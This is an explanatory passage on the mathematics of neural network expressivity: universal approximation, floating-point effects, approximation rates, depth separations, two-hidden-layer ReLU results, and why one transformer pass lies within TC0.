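Networks can get close to the risk of a Bayes predictor even if it has jumps, because risk is an average over inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. Two ReLU units can make a ramp of width δ centred on the jump. The ramp's largest error is always 1/2, but its average squared error is δ/12, which goes to zero as δ does.

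However, the N required depends on the target, and any fixed N leaves a large approximation error on some targets. With one input, a network in $F_N$ computes a function with at most N + 1 straight pieces. If the target is a sine wave with far more than N oscillations, the best network in $F_N$ does barely better than always returning 0. Jiao and colleagues call the classical theorems qualitative because the theorems don't show how fast the error falls as the network grows.

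The theorem also does not establish how many examples a learner needs or whether training finds good weights. The hat construction computes its weights from the values of f, which the learner does not know. The class of networks of all widths can fit any finite set of labelled points, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it just as it does to the class of all functions.

A network can grow deeper instead of wider, but only if its layers are wide enough. In 2017, Zhou Lu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with n + 4 units per layer, where n is the number of inputs, can get arbitrarily close on average to any integrable function if they have enough layers. Networks with n or fewer units per layer can't do this for every integrable function. For example, with one input and one unit per layer, each layer's output either never decreases or never increases as its input grows, and the same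 is true of the whole network. The network therefore can't represent a function that rises and then falls, however deep it is.

### Transformers

*Transformers*, the architecture behind current language models, turn one sequence of vectors into another. Their *attention* layers add to each vector a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence, and a small ordinary network then processes each vector separately. These steps don't depend on order, so swapping two inputs just swaps their outputs. To make order matter, designers usually add a *positional encoding*, a different vector for each position.

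Chulhee Yun and colleagues extended universal approximation to transformers in 2019. For sequences of a given length, transformers without positional encodings can get arbitrarily close, on average over a bounded region, to any continuous function whose outputs are reordered in the same way as its inputs. With learned positional encodings, they can also approximate continuous functions that lack this property. As in the original theorem, the network may have to grow as the required accuracy increases.

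### What changes when numbers are finite

These proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round every sum and product to the nearest number their format can represent. The 16-bit format known as *half precision*, for example, has 1,024 evenly spaced numbers from 1 up to 2, and another 1,024 each from 2 up to 4, from 4 up to 8, and so on.

Rounding makes the set of possible inputs finite, so a network can match a target exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some network outputs the function's rounded value at every input. The result covers ReLU and most other activation functions in use.

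The network may have to be enormous. Two half-precision inputs between −1 and 1 have about 940 million combinations. A network with W half-precision weights has at most 65,536^W different settings. Representing most functions from these inputs to a half-precision output therefore takes about 940 million weights, no fewer than the number of entries in a table that lists the output for every combination.

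Finite precision also changes which activation functions work. With exact numbers, a network with the identity activation, σ(z) = z, computes only straight lines and planes. Hwang and colleagues show that with rounding, such networks can represent every target. For example, between 1,024 and 2,048, half precision can represent only whole numbers. If one layer adds 1,024 to an input between 0 and 1 and the next layer subtracts it, rounding makes the result a step function, equal to 0 for inputs up to 1/2 and 1 for larger ones.

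Conversely, networks with cosine activations are universal over the real numbers but fail when the computer rounds cosine correctly. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out that the first layer has to distinguish every pair of inputs, because later layers cannot recover a difference that the first one loses. If the inputs range from −8,192 to 8,192 in half precision, no cosine layer distinguishes zero from the smallest positive number. A weight large enough to move the two apart would make the largest inputs overflow. Any smaller weight leaves both so close to zero that their cosines round to 1. Adding a constant does not help, because it is either just as small or large enough that rounding removes the difference. The paper also proves that, for most activation functions in use, four layers are enough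 to represent any target on a wide range of inputs. The proof holds whatever order the hardware adds numbers in, and it allows for small errors in computing the activation function.

Rounding limits the sequence lengths on which transformers can represent every order-ignoring function, a cutoff that doesn't exist with exact arithmetic. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) assume that attention adds its terms from left to right. If a number format stores p binary digits after the leading one, transformers can represent all of these functions exactly on sequences of up to 6 × 2^p − 2 vectors, but cannot represent all of them on sequences of 9 × 2^p or more. These two lengths are 6,142 and 9,216 for half precision, where p is 10, and 22 and 36 for one 8-bit format.

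The cutoff exists because long sums stop growing. In half precision, adding 1 repeatedly gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 cannot be represented and the sum rounds back down. A transformer therefore cannot keep an exact count of identical vectors in a long run. Suppose a sequence consists of 4,000 copies of one vector followed by 7,000 copies of another. Replacing the last copy of the first vector with the second does not change the output at any other position, so no half-precision transformer can output at every position whether the number of copies of the first vector is even.

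Rounding also makes left-to-right sums depend on the order of their terms, so these transformers can detect order without positional encodings, except for a swap of the first two vectors. Adding a positional encoding can lose information, because two different inputs may then round to the same number. Storing the position in a separate coordinate avoids this. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, which covers inputs of unlimited length, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) also identify precision, together with depth, as a main factor in what transformers with extra blank inputs can compute.

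Exact matching extends to *gradients*, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) prove in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that a network can match almost any target values while its software-computed gradients match almost any other set of numbers. For example, a network could perform a task perfectly while its computed gradient is zero at every input, which would defeat attacks that use gradients to find inputs that mislead it.

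### Classes with no best member

With exact numbers, a class of fixed size may have no best-in-class predictor, as with the S-shaped curves that steepen towards a step. The ramp of width δ behaves in the same way. Two ReLU units compute it as

$$g_\delta(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{2}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{2})}{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.1, the output weights are 10 and −10 and the average squared error against the step is 0.0083. With δ = 0.001, the weights are 1,000 and −1,000 and the error is 0.000083. As δ shrinks, the error tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. The infimum of the error is therefore zero, but no network attains it, because every network in the class is continuous and the step is not. The decomposition into three errors still holds if the infimum replaces the best member's risk.

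Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, use the same idea to prove that this happens for all common activation functions and any fixed number of layers, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units. The class is then not *closed*, meaning that a sequence of its members can converge to a function outside it.

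Measuring the largest error instead of the average one does not remove the problem for most activation functions. For example, if the activation is the S-shaped function tanh and the target is y = x, the one-unit network tanh(hx)/h gets uniformly closer to x on any bounded interval as h shrinks, while its output weight 1/h grows without limit. But no tanh network equals x, even on an interval. ReLU networks with one hidden layer are an exception, because their class is closed under the largest error. Petersen and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of deeper ReLU networks. According to *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020), Girosi and Poggio showed in 1990 that the class of fixed-size networks with S-shaped activation functions is not closed. They claimed the same for all non-linear activation functions, but the ReLU result refutes that general claim.

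In such cases, the weights must grow without bound. If a sequence of networks approached the infimum while all their weights stayed below some limit, a subsequence of their weight settings would converge to a particular setting. Since a network's output depends continuously on its weights, the network with that setting would attain the infimum, and the class would have a best member. Limiting the size of the weights therefore guarantees a best member, though it may raise the approximation error.

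The same thing can happen when a network learns from examples. Petersen and colleagues prove that if the Bayes predictor under squared loss has no best approximation in the class, then the weights of networks that fit the sample almost as well as possible must grow without limit as the sample grows. In the step example with n evenly spaced inputs, a ramp that fits every example must rise between the two inputs on either side of the jump, so its slope must be at least n. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) shows that a ReLU network with two outputs may have no best weights even for a fixed, finite set of examples. Petersen and colleagues warn that large weights make training numerically unstable.

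Rounding removes this difficulty. A network of fixed size has only finitely many weight settings in half precision, so one of them has the lowest risk. The weights in that setting may still be close to the largest numbers the format allows.

### Whether universality tells architectures apart

Many families of functions are universal. Petersen and Zech give the example of polynomials, which can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region if their degree can grow. A network with a polynomial activation function fails because adding units does not raise the degree. Lookup tables are also universal, because a table can divide the region into small boxes and store one value for each. If numbers have finite precision, a table can even list every input. So universality cannot explain why a neural network predicts better than a polynomial or a table, or why one kind of network works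 better than another. Any explanation has to involve how large the network must be, how many examples it needs, or which predictor training produces.

Still, universality rules out one possible reason for failure, as Hwang and colleagues show for image recognition. A classifier is *provably robust* if someone can prove that small changes to an image do not change the label it assigns. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best ordinary networks label over 99% of images correctly, but the best provably robust ones label less than 63% correctly. Researchers wondered whether networks that allow such proofs can represent accurate classifiers at all. Hwang and colleagues prove that they can. If any robust classifier exists, some floating-point network gives the same answers, and a standard method that computes bounds on the network's outputs can prove its robustness.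 This doesn't show that networks of the sizes people train could close the gap, so the cause may still be size, data or training.

Knowing that a family is not universal is more informative than knowing that it is. If a family is not universal, its approximation error for some target stays above a fixed positive value however large its members grow, and only a different kind of class can remove that error.

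## Proofs of how much error remains at a given size and depth

The universal approximation theorem does not give the size of the network needed. *Approximation rates* bound the error that remains when a network of a given width and depth has the best possible weights. Most of these bounds hold for every target in some family, such as all functions with bounded second derivatives. In most of these theorems, "error" means the largest gap between network and target on a bounded region. Under squared loss, the approximation error is at most the square of that gap.

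### The curse of dimensionality

Take targets with d inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose that their partial derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. A simple approximation cuts each axis into K parts, which gives K^d boxes. On each box it replaces the target with a polynomial that matches the target's value and its derivatives below order s at one corner. By Taylor's theorem, the error is of order K^(−s). Each box needs a fixed number of coefficients, so the number of parameters W grows like K^d, and therefore

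$$\varepsilon \approx W^{-s/d}, \qquad W \approx \varepsilon^{-d/s}$$

Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 with s = 2 takes about 10^5 parameters for 10 inputs and 10^50 for 100 inputs. Richard Bellman named this kind of growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Smoother targets need fewer parameters. With s = 20, 100 inputs take only about 10^5.

Neural networks can carry out the same scheme. Yarotsky (2016) proves in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* that a ReLU network with about ε^(−d/s) ln(1/ε) weights and depth that grows like ln(1/ε) can approximate every target in the family to within ε.

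### How much information a weight can hold

In the worst case no class does much better, because the family of smooth targets is varied. Consider the targets that have one smooth bump in each of the K^d boxes, pointing either up or down. A bump that fits its box and keeps its derivatives within the limit can be about K^(−s) high. Every pattern of ups and downs is an allowed target, so there are 2^(K^d) such targets, and no single function comes within a bump's height of two of them. A class whose error is below ε = K^(−s) on all of them therefore has at least 2^(K^d) members, so its weights have to hold about K^d = ε^(−d/s) bits of information about the target.

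The number of weights this takes depends on how many bits each weight holds. W weights of 16 bits each hold 16W bits, so W must be at least ε^(−d/s)/16, up to a constant that depends on s and d.

An exact real number, however, can hold any number of digits, and a deep network can read them off one after another, which is called *bit extraction*. Assuming that the weights vary continuously with the target rules this out. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that any approximation method with this continuity needs at least about ε^(−d/s) parameters. But the best weights need not vary continuously. Yarotsky constructs six-layer networks that approximate one-input targets with bounded slope using about 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) weights, fewer than the 1/ε that continuity would require. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), which DeVore co-wrote, criticises the assumption as too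 weak, because a continuous rule for choosing weights may still be too numerically unstable for a computer to carry out.

If the weights need not depend continuously on the target function, the lower bound comes from the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. A class of networks that can reproduce every pattern of bumps can label the centres of the K^d boxes in every possible way. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights grows no faster than W², so W must be at least about ε^(−d/(2s)). For 100 inputs, s = 2 and an error of 0.1, this is 10^25, compared with 10^50 under the continuity condition. Very deep networks of fixed width reach this rate by bit extraction.

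Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, settles the exact trade-off between width N and depth L. The smallest error attainable for the whole family is, up to constants,

$$(N^2L^2\log N)^{-s/d}$$

Such a network has about N²L weights, so on average each one holds about L log N digits. Neighbouring boxes have similar Taylor coefficients, so Nagler's construction reaches this limit by storing only the differences between them, one digit each, and rebuilding the coefficients from these. The matching lower bound assumes weights no larger than some power of N. With unlimited weights, it still holds if the depth is at most a power of the width. It is not known whether huge weights could help in much deeper networks.

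All of these bounds concern the hardest target in the family. Yarotsky also proves that for any s and d there is a single target that requires a large network at some accuracies ε, though the guaranteed size is much smaller, about ε^(−d/(9s)). *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) notes that most functions of practical interest may still have good weights that vary continuously with the target and avoid the curse of dimensionality. Avoiding the curse requires a further assumption about the target or the inputs.

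### Barron's theorem

In 1993 Andrew Barron found a large family of targets for which the exponent of the error does not depend on the number of inputs. Write the target as a sum of waves,

$$f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}F(\omega)\,d\omega, \qquad C=\int |\omega|\,|F(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

Here the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave, and |F(ω)| its amplitude. The number C, called a *Fourier moment*, adds up frequency times amplitude over all the waves. If C is finite and the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin, then for each n some network with one hidden layer of n S-shaped units has a mean squared error of at most

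$$\frac{(2rC)^2}{n}$$

This holds for any input distribution within that distance. If rC = 1, 400 units give a mean squared error of 4/400 = 0.01, or a typical gap of 0.1. With 100 inputs, such a network has 40,801 parameters rather than 10^50.

The proof works by random sampling. Each wave varies in only one direction. Within distance r of the origin, its phase ω·x covers an interval of length 2r|ω|, so its total rise and fall is at most 2r|ω| times its amplitude. Any curve of one variable is a sum of small upward and downward steps whose heights add up to its total rise and fall. Adding the waves together therefore gives f(x) − f(0) as a sum of steps whose heights total at most 2rC, and a very steep S-shaped unit is nearly a step.

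We draw n steps at random, with probabilities proportional to their heights. We give each one the height 2rC/n, keep its sign, and add them up. If the original heights total exactly 2rC, the expected value of this sum at every input x is f(x) − f(0). If they total less, we use the smaller total in place of 2rC. A single draw, before the division by n, never exceeds 2rC in size, so its variance is at most (2rC)². The average of n independent draws therefore has a variance of at most (2rC)²/n. This variance is the expected squared error of a random network, and at least one network must do as well as the average.

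Jiao and colleagues describe Barron's exponent as independent of dimension, but C can depend on dimension. For the bell-shaped target exp(−|x|²/2), the amplitudes form a standard normal distribution, and C is about √d, or 10 for 100 inputs, which is small enough for the bound to be useful. C grows much faster when the target is a product of one factor √e · x exp(−x²/2) for each input. This product never exceeds 1 in size, but each extra input multiplies C by slightly more than 1.3, so C is about 10^13 for 100 inputs. Barron's bound is then useless, although it does not prove that the target needs a huge number of units.

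The classical formula gives the same rate as Barron's theorem, W^(−1/2), when s = d/2. A moderate value of C therefore has a similar effect to smoothness that increases with the number of inputs.

### Targets made of small parts, and data on thin sets

A target may have many inputs but combine only a few at a time. Suppose functions of two inputs combine 100 inputs in pairs, further functions combine the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. That takes 99 functions in seven rounds. If each function has s = 2 and does not magnify errors in its inputs, errors at worst add up over the rounds, so each function can have an error of 0.1/7 for a total error of at most 0.1. By the formula with d = 2, each function needs about 70 parameters, and the whole target needs about 7,000. Yarotsky credits Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues, in 2016, with defining families of targets through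 diagrams of such combinations and proving bounds for deep networks that follow them, whereas a network with a single hidden layer has no intermediate results to combine.

The inputs can also have a simple structure. Photographs of one object taken from every angle may have a million pixels each, but only three angles distinguish them, so they lie on a three-dimensional surface in a million-dimensional space. Risk counts errors only where inputs occur, so an approximation needs boxes only along that surface. If inputs of 100 measurements each lie on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, the estimated number of parameters for an error of 0.1 falls from 10^50 to about 10^5, times a constant that depends on how the surface curves. The *manifold hypothesis* is the conjecture that much real data lies on such low-dimensional surfaces.

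### The sawtooth

The rates above allow any depth but do not explain what depth contributes. The clearest example uses one input. The *tent map* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

$$g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12), \qquad 0\le x\le 1$$

Composing g with itself gives a function with two teeth and four straight pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy of g makes a complete tooth. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, g(x) falls back to 0, and the second copy makes another tooth. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth and pieces, so k copies make a *sawtooth* with 2^k pieces. A network needs two units for each copy, or 2k units in k hidden layers.

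A network with one hidden layer of N units has at most N + 1 pieces, so it needs at least 2^k − 1 units to produce the same sawtooth. For k = 20, the deep network has 40 units and the shallow one needs at least 1,048,575.

In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), Matus Telgarsky derives a general limit from the same count. The sum of a function with a pieces and one with b pieces has at most a + b pieces, but their composition can have ab. A ReLU network with l hidden layers of m units therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces. To produce the sawtooth for k = 20, a network with two hidden layers needs at least 512 units per layer, and one with four needs at least 16.

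A network with far fewer pieces than the sawtooth can't approximate it well. A horizontal line at height 1/2 cuts the sawtooth into triangles that lie alternately above and below the line. The network crosses this line rarely, so it stays on one side for many triangles in a row and is on the wrong side for about half of them. If x is uniform, its mean squared error is at least about 1/24, compared with 1/12 for always returning 1/2.

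Telgarsky's later paper, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), turns this into a *depth separation*, a proof that small deep networks can compute functions that shallower networks cannot approximate unless they are very large. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for every large enough L there is a function that a ReLU network can compute with on the order of L² layers and L² units, but that no ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L units approximates well on average. The proof uses L² because a network with L hidden layers and 2^L units has at most 2^(L²) pieces, and the sawtooth has several times as many. The lower bound also covers some convolutional networks and boosted decision trees, according to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026).

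### From the sawtooth to smooth functions

Yarotsky uses the sawtooth to approximate x², a target with no oscillations at all. Start with the straight line y = x, which meets x² at 0 and 1 and lies 1/4 above it in the middle. Subtract a quarter of the tent map. The result meets x² at 0, 1/2 and 1, and the largest gap is now 1/16. Subtracting 1/16 of the two-tooth sawtooth makes it meet x² at every quarter, and the gap drops to 1/64. Writing $g_j$ for j copies of the tent map in a row, m rounds give

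$$f_m(x)=x-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_j(x)}{4^j}, \qquad \max_{0\le x\le 1}|f_m(x)-x^2|=2^{-2m-2}$$

The network computes every $g_j$ on the way to $g_m$, so it only has to pass each one on to the output. Ten rounds use 20 units and leave an error of about 0.00000024. The sum of hats with 20 units in one hidden layer leaves an error of up to 1/1600, or about 0.0006.

A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, because a product is a combination of squares. It can therefore evaluate polynomials, and Yarotsky's network computes the Taylor polynomial for each box this way.

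Depth is also necessary for this efficiency. Yarotsky proves that a network with h hidden layers needs at least about ε^(−1/(2h)) units to approximate any nonlinear target with continuous second derivatives to error ε. For an error of 10^(−12) on x², ignoring constants, one hidden layer needs at least about a million units and two need about a thousand, while the sawtooth construction uses 38 units in 19 layers. The saving in units grows exponentially with the number of correct digits, but depth does not remove the curse of dimensionality, since a general smooth target still needs a polynomial for every box.

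### One extra layer in many dimensions

Adding one hidden layer can exponentially reduce the width needed to approximate a function of many inputs. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) construct a function of d inputs that a small network with two hidden layers can compute. A network with one hidden layer cannot approximate it with error below a certain constant unless the network's width is exponential in d. The result holds for almost all activation functions in use.

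The target depends almost entirely on the distance of the input from the origin. Two hidden layers suit such *radial* functions. The first computes an approximate square of each coordinate, the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, and the second applies a function of that one number. A unit in a single hidden layer varies in only one direction, so it consists of waves in that direction. Eldan and Shamir choose the input distribution so that each unit can account only for waves whose frequency vectors lie in a narrow tube around its direction. The waves in the target spread over all directions, and the number of tubes needed to cover a substantial share of them grows exponentially with the dimension.

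*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) extends this to simpler targets, including the function that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. Eldan and Shamir's target is close to a signed sum of such functions, so if one hidden layer of modest width could approximate each of them accurately, it could approximate the sum too. With d inputs, two hidden layers of width about d²/δ approximate the ball function to within δ. One hidden layer needs width exponential in d to get the error below about 1/d⁴, which is 10^(−8) for 100 inputs, up to a constant. The theorem doesn't rule out a modest network with one hidden layer getting fairly close.

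With Eldan, they later showed in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) that this limitation is partly unavoidable. If a radial target changes no faster than its input, one hidden layer can approximate it to any fixed error ε with a width polynomial in the number of inputs d. So for radial targets, a separation at constant accuracy requires functions that get steeper as d grows. But the degree of the polynomial rises like ε^(−9), so the guarantee is practical only for very rough approximations.

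### Exact computation with two hidden layers

Other papers study how many hidden layers a ReLU network needs to compute a function exactly on all inputs, with no limit on width. ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, and no others. Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun showed in 2005 that every such function of n inputs is a signed sum of maxima of n + 1 linear functions. The maximum is therefore the test case, since any number of hidden layers that is enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers is enough for every such function of n inputs.

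A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Comparing numbers in pairs, then comparing the larger number from each pair, and so on, gives the maximum of n numbers in log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. In *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu, Marco Di Summa and Martin Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network can do this with fewer hidden layers. In 2023, Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights.

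The general conjecture is false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, compute the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament takes three. If the numbers are a, b, t, u and v, their formula amounts to

$$2\max(a,b,t,u,v)=Q+(P_a+P_b+P_u+P_v)-(R_{au}+R_{av}+R_{bu}+R_{bv})$$

Each of the nine terms is a maximum that two hidden layers can compute. For example,

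$$P_a=\max\big(\max(a,u)+\max(a,v),\;a+b,\;2t\big)$$

$$Q=\max(a+b,\;u+v,\;2t)$$

$$R_{au}=\max(a+b,\;u+v,\;a+u,\;2t)$$

The other terms follow by swapping a with b, u with v, or the pair a, b with the pair u, v. If a is the largest input, $P_a$ equals 2a, $P_b$ cancels $R_{bu}$, $P_u$ cancels $R_{au}$, $P_v$ cancels $R_{av}$ and Q cancels $R_{bv}$, so the total is 2a. By symmetry, the same happens if b, u or v is the largest. If t is the largest, all nine terms equal 2t, and adding five of them and subtracting the other four gives 2t. Halving the total gives the maximum.

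Bakaev and colleagues use this formula repeatedly to compute the maximum of n numbers in about log₃ n hidden layers. In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026), Kilian Rueß and colleagues use a computer search to show that two hidden layers are enough for up to 12 numbers. They fix a finite list of building blocks, use the symmetry of the maximum to consider only inputs in increasing order, and solve the resulting linear equations exactly. They conjecture that two hidden layers are enough for any n.

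*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that for any ReLU network, however deep, some network with two hidden layers computes the same function.

| Construction | Numbers with 2 hidden layers | With 3 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Bakaev and colleagues | 5 | 11 | 29 |
| *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* | 12 | 72 | 432 |
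| Brunck and colleagues | any | any | any |

Brunck and colleagues' proof translates functions into solids. The maximum of several linear functions corresponds to a solid with one corner for each function, and the maximum of n numbers corresponds to a *simplex*, the general form of the triangle and the tetrahedron. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one solid to every point of the other, and taking their maximum corresponds to forming the smallest convex solid that contains both. One hidden layer can make slanted boxes, and a second can join a box to a point to form a pyramid. The proof shows that the simplex is a combination of such pyramids, some with negative coefficients, plus solids of lower dimension, which the same argument handles. The AI agent Claude Code wrote a machine-checked version of one of their two proofs.

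A shallower network needs more width to compute the maximum of its inputs. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplifies the two-hidden-layer construction and counts its units. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament, which compares the numbers in pairs, uses about 30 units in four hidden layers. Nobody has proved that two hidden layers need anywhere near 1.25 trillion units. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that at any fixed depth the width must grow faster than the number of inputs, which leaves a very large gap between the proven minimum and the size of the known construction.

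The depth needed also depends on which weights are allowed. According to Brunck and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers for the maximum of n numbers must divide by every prime up to about √n. This is why the conjecture remains true for whole-number weights, and why decimal-fraction weights, which allow division by 2 and 5 but not by 3, need at least log₃ n hidden layers. One division at the end can be enough. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (2026) shows that two hidden layers with whole-number weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, and that for seven numbers the smallest possible multiple is either two or six.

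Computing a function exactly can also require depth that approximating it does not. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, describe functions of n bits that a network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes exactly. Any network of depth d and width w that computes them exactly must have w^d at least of order 2^n. But a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the output truncated to polynomially many binary digits.

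### Whether these targets are natural or learnable

The sawtooth is sensitive to its weights. If the weights of the tent map are half as large, the peak is only 1/2 high. Every later copy then only rescales the tooth, so the output has two pieces however many copies follow. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) uses such changes of slope to show how much Telgarsky's example depends on exact parameters. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in 2019 that for typical random weights, the number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

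Depth's advantage also depends on how one measures size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) replaces the number of units with a norm, which measures how large the weights are when combined across layers. Each copy of the tent map doubles the sawtooth's steepness, and the norm needed to represent the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of copies at every depth. By this measure, depth brings little or no benefit. But the individual weights are no larger than 4, so depth keeps its advantage when the limit applies to each weight.

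A more serious objection is that gradient descent can fail to find the weights that compute the sawtooth, even though they exist. Suppose a network starts with pieces much longer than the teeth. Over each long piece the teeth average out to 1/2, so the mean squared error is close to 1/12 plus the network's mean squared distance from 1/2. Gradient descent then pushes the output towards 1/2 rather than towards the sawtooth.

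In 2019 Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved that deep networks can efficiently represent the labels of certain fractal data, whose pattern repeats at ever smaller scales, but shallow networks cannot. If most of the examples differ only at the finest scale, however, gradient-based training of the deep network is likely to fail. If many examples differ at coarse scales, training can make initial progress, but a shallow network also does fairly well. They conjectured that, in general, deep networks can learn only what shallower ones can already approximate to some degree. With Gilad Yehudai and Shamir, they proved a version of this in 2021 for gradient descent under certain conditions.

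However, that condition is weak because the shallow network only has to do slightly better than a constant. A deep network may still be far more accurate. For example, a straight line already captures most of x², and added depth efficiently supplies the remaining digits of accuracy. The square is also a natural target, since networks need products to evaluate polynomials.

Safran and Jason Lee proved in 2022 that training can exploit an extra layer. Gradient descent can efficiently learn the indicator function of a ball using a network with two layers of S-shaped units, the first of which stays fixed at its random starting weights. For some input distributions, no efficient algorithm can train a network with a single such layer to an error below about 1/d⁴, where d is the input dimension, and with a standard form of gradient descent the error stays above a fixed constant.

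## Proofs of what transformers can and cannot compute

The bounds on width and depth apply to networks with a fixed number of inputs. A transformer applies the same weights to sequences of any length, so theorists ask which tasks a single transformer can do correctly at every length. This depends on how many layers it has, how precisely it represents numbers, and how much text it writes before it answers.

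### One pass through a transformer

Text enters a language model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the transformer turns each token into a vector. From the vector at position i, an attention layer computes a *query* $q_i$, a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$ by multiplying it by three trained matrices. In a sequence of n tokens, the layer then takes this average for position i, applies a further trained matrix to it and adds the result to the position's vector:

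$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{s_{ij}}}, \qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here m is the length of the queries and keys. Positions whose keys match the query get most of the weight. A small ReLU network then transforms each position's vector separately. After a fixed number of such layers, the transformer computes its answer from the vector at the last position. Many proofs use *hard attention*, a simplification in which each position averages only over the positions with the highest score, or copies from just one of them.

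The proofs also have to specify the precision of the numbers a transformer computes with. An average over n positions can change by as little as 1/n when one token changes, and recording a change that small takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a precision proportional to log n as a common choice. Transformers would be unrealistically powerful with exact real numbers and are much weaker with a constant number of bits.

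### Circuits with majority gates

Theorists compare transformers with *circuits*, which are networks of gates that operate on bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is the number of its gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task on sequences of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n.

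The class *AC0* contains the tasks that such circuit families can perform with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of n. *Parity*, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, is not in AC0. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites a 1986 theorem by Johan Håstad that a circuit of depth h needs at least about $2^{n^{1/(h-1)}}$ gates to compute the parity of n bits, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For 10,000 bits and depth three, the exponent is on the order of 100.

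The class *TC0* also allows *majority gates*, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding inputs fixed at 0 or 1 turns a majority gate into a test for "at least k ones", for any k. A circuit can then compute parity by checking whether the number of ones is exactly k for some odd k. The number is exactly k if it is at least k but not at least k + 1, and an OR gate combines the results for all odd k. For a sequence of n bits, this takes about n of these tests, and the depth is four however long the sequence is.

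### Why one pass stays within TC0

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that every task a fixed transformer with logarithmic precision can perform in one pass lies in TC0. David Chiang later extended the result to much higher precision. To see why the original result holds, suppose the network rounds every intermediate number to a fixed multiple of log₂ n bits. A circuit can then reproduce one layer as follows.

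1. The score $s_{ij}$ depends only on the vectors at positions i and j. Together these have b = c log₂ n bits for some constant c, so they can take only $2^b = n^c$ different values. A circuit can store the score for each value in a table, with one AND gate to recognise each row and OR gates to combine the rows. The table has polynomial size and constant depth.
2. Similar tables supply $e^{s_{ij}}$ and its product with each coordinate of $v_j$.
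3. The sums run over all n positions, so no table of polynomial size can hold them. This step needs majority gates. A whole number a with about log₂ n bits is at most some power of n, say M. The circuit replaces a with M wires, of which exactly a carry a 1. The sum of n such numbers is then the number of 1s on nM wires, which threshold tests can count. Positive and negative terms get separate counts.
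4. The two sums again have about log₂ n bits each, so another table divides one by the other.
5. The small ReLU network reads a single position's vector, and a table handles that too.

Each layer therefore adds a constant depth and polynomially many gates, and a fixed number of layers keeps the total within TC0.

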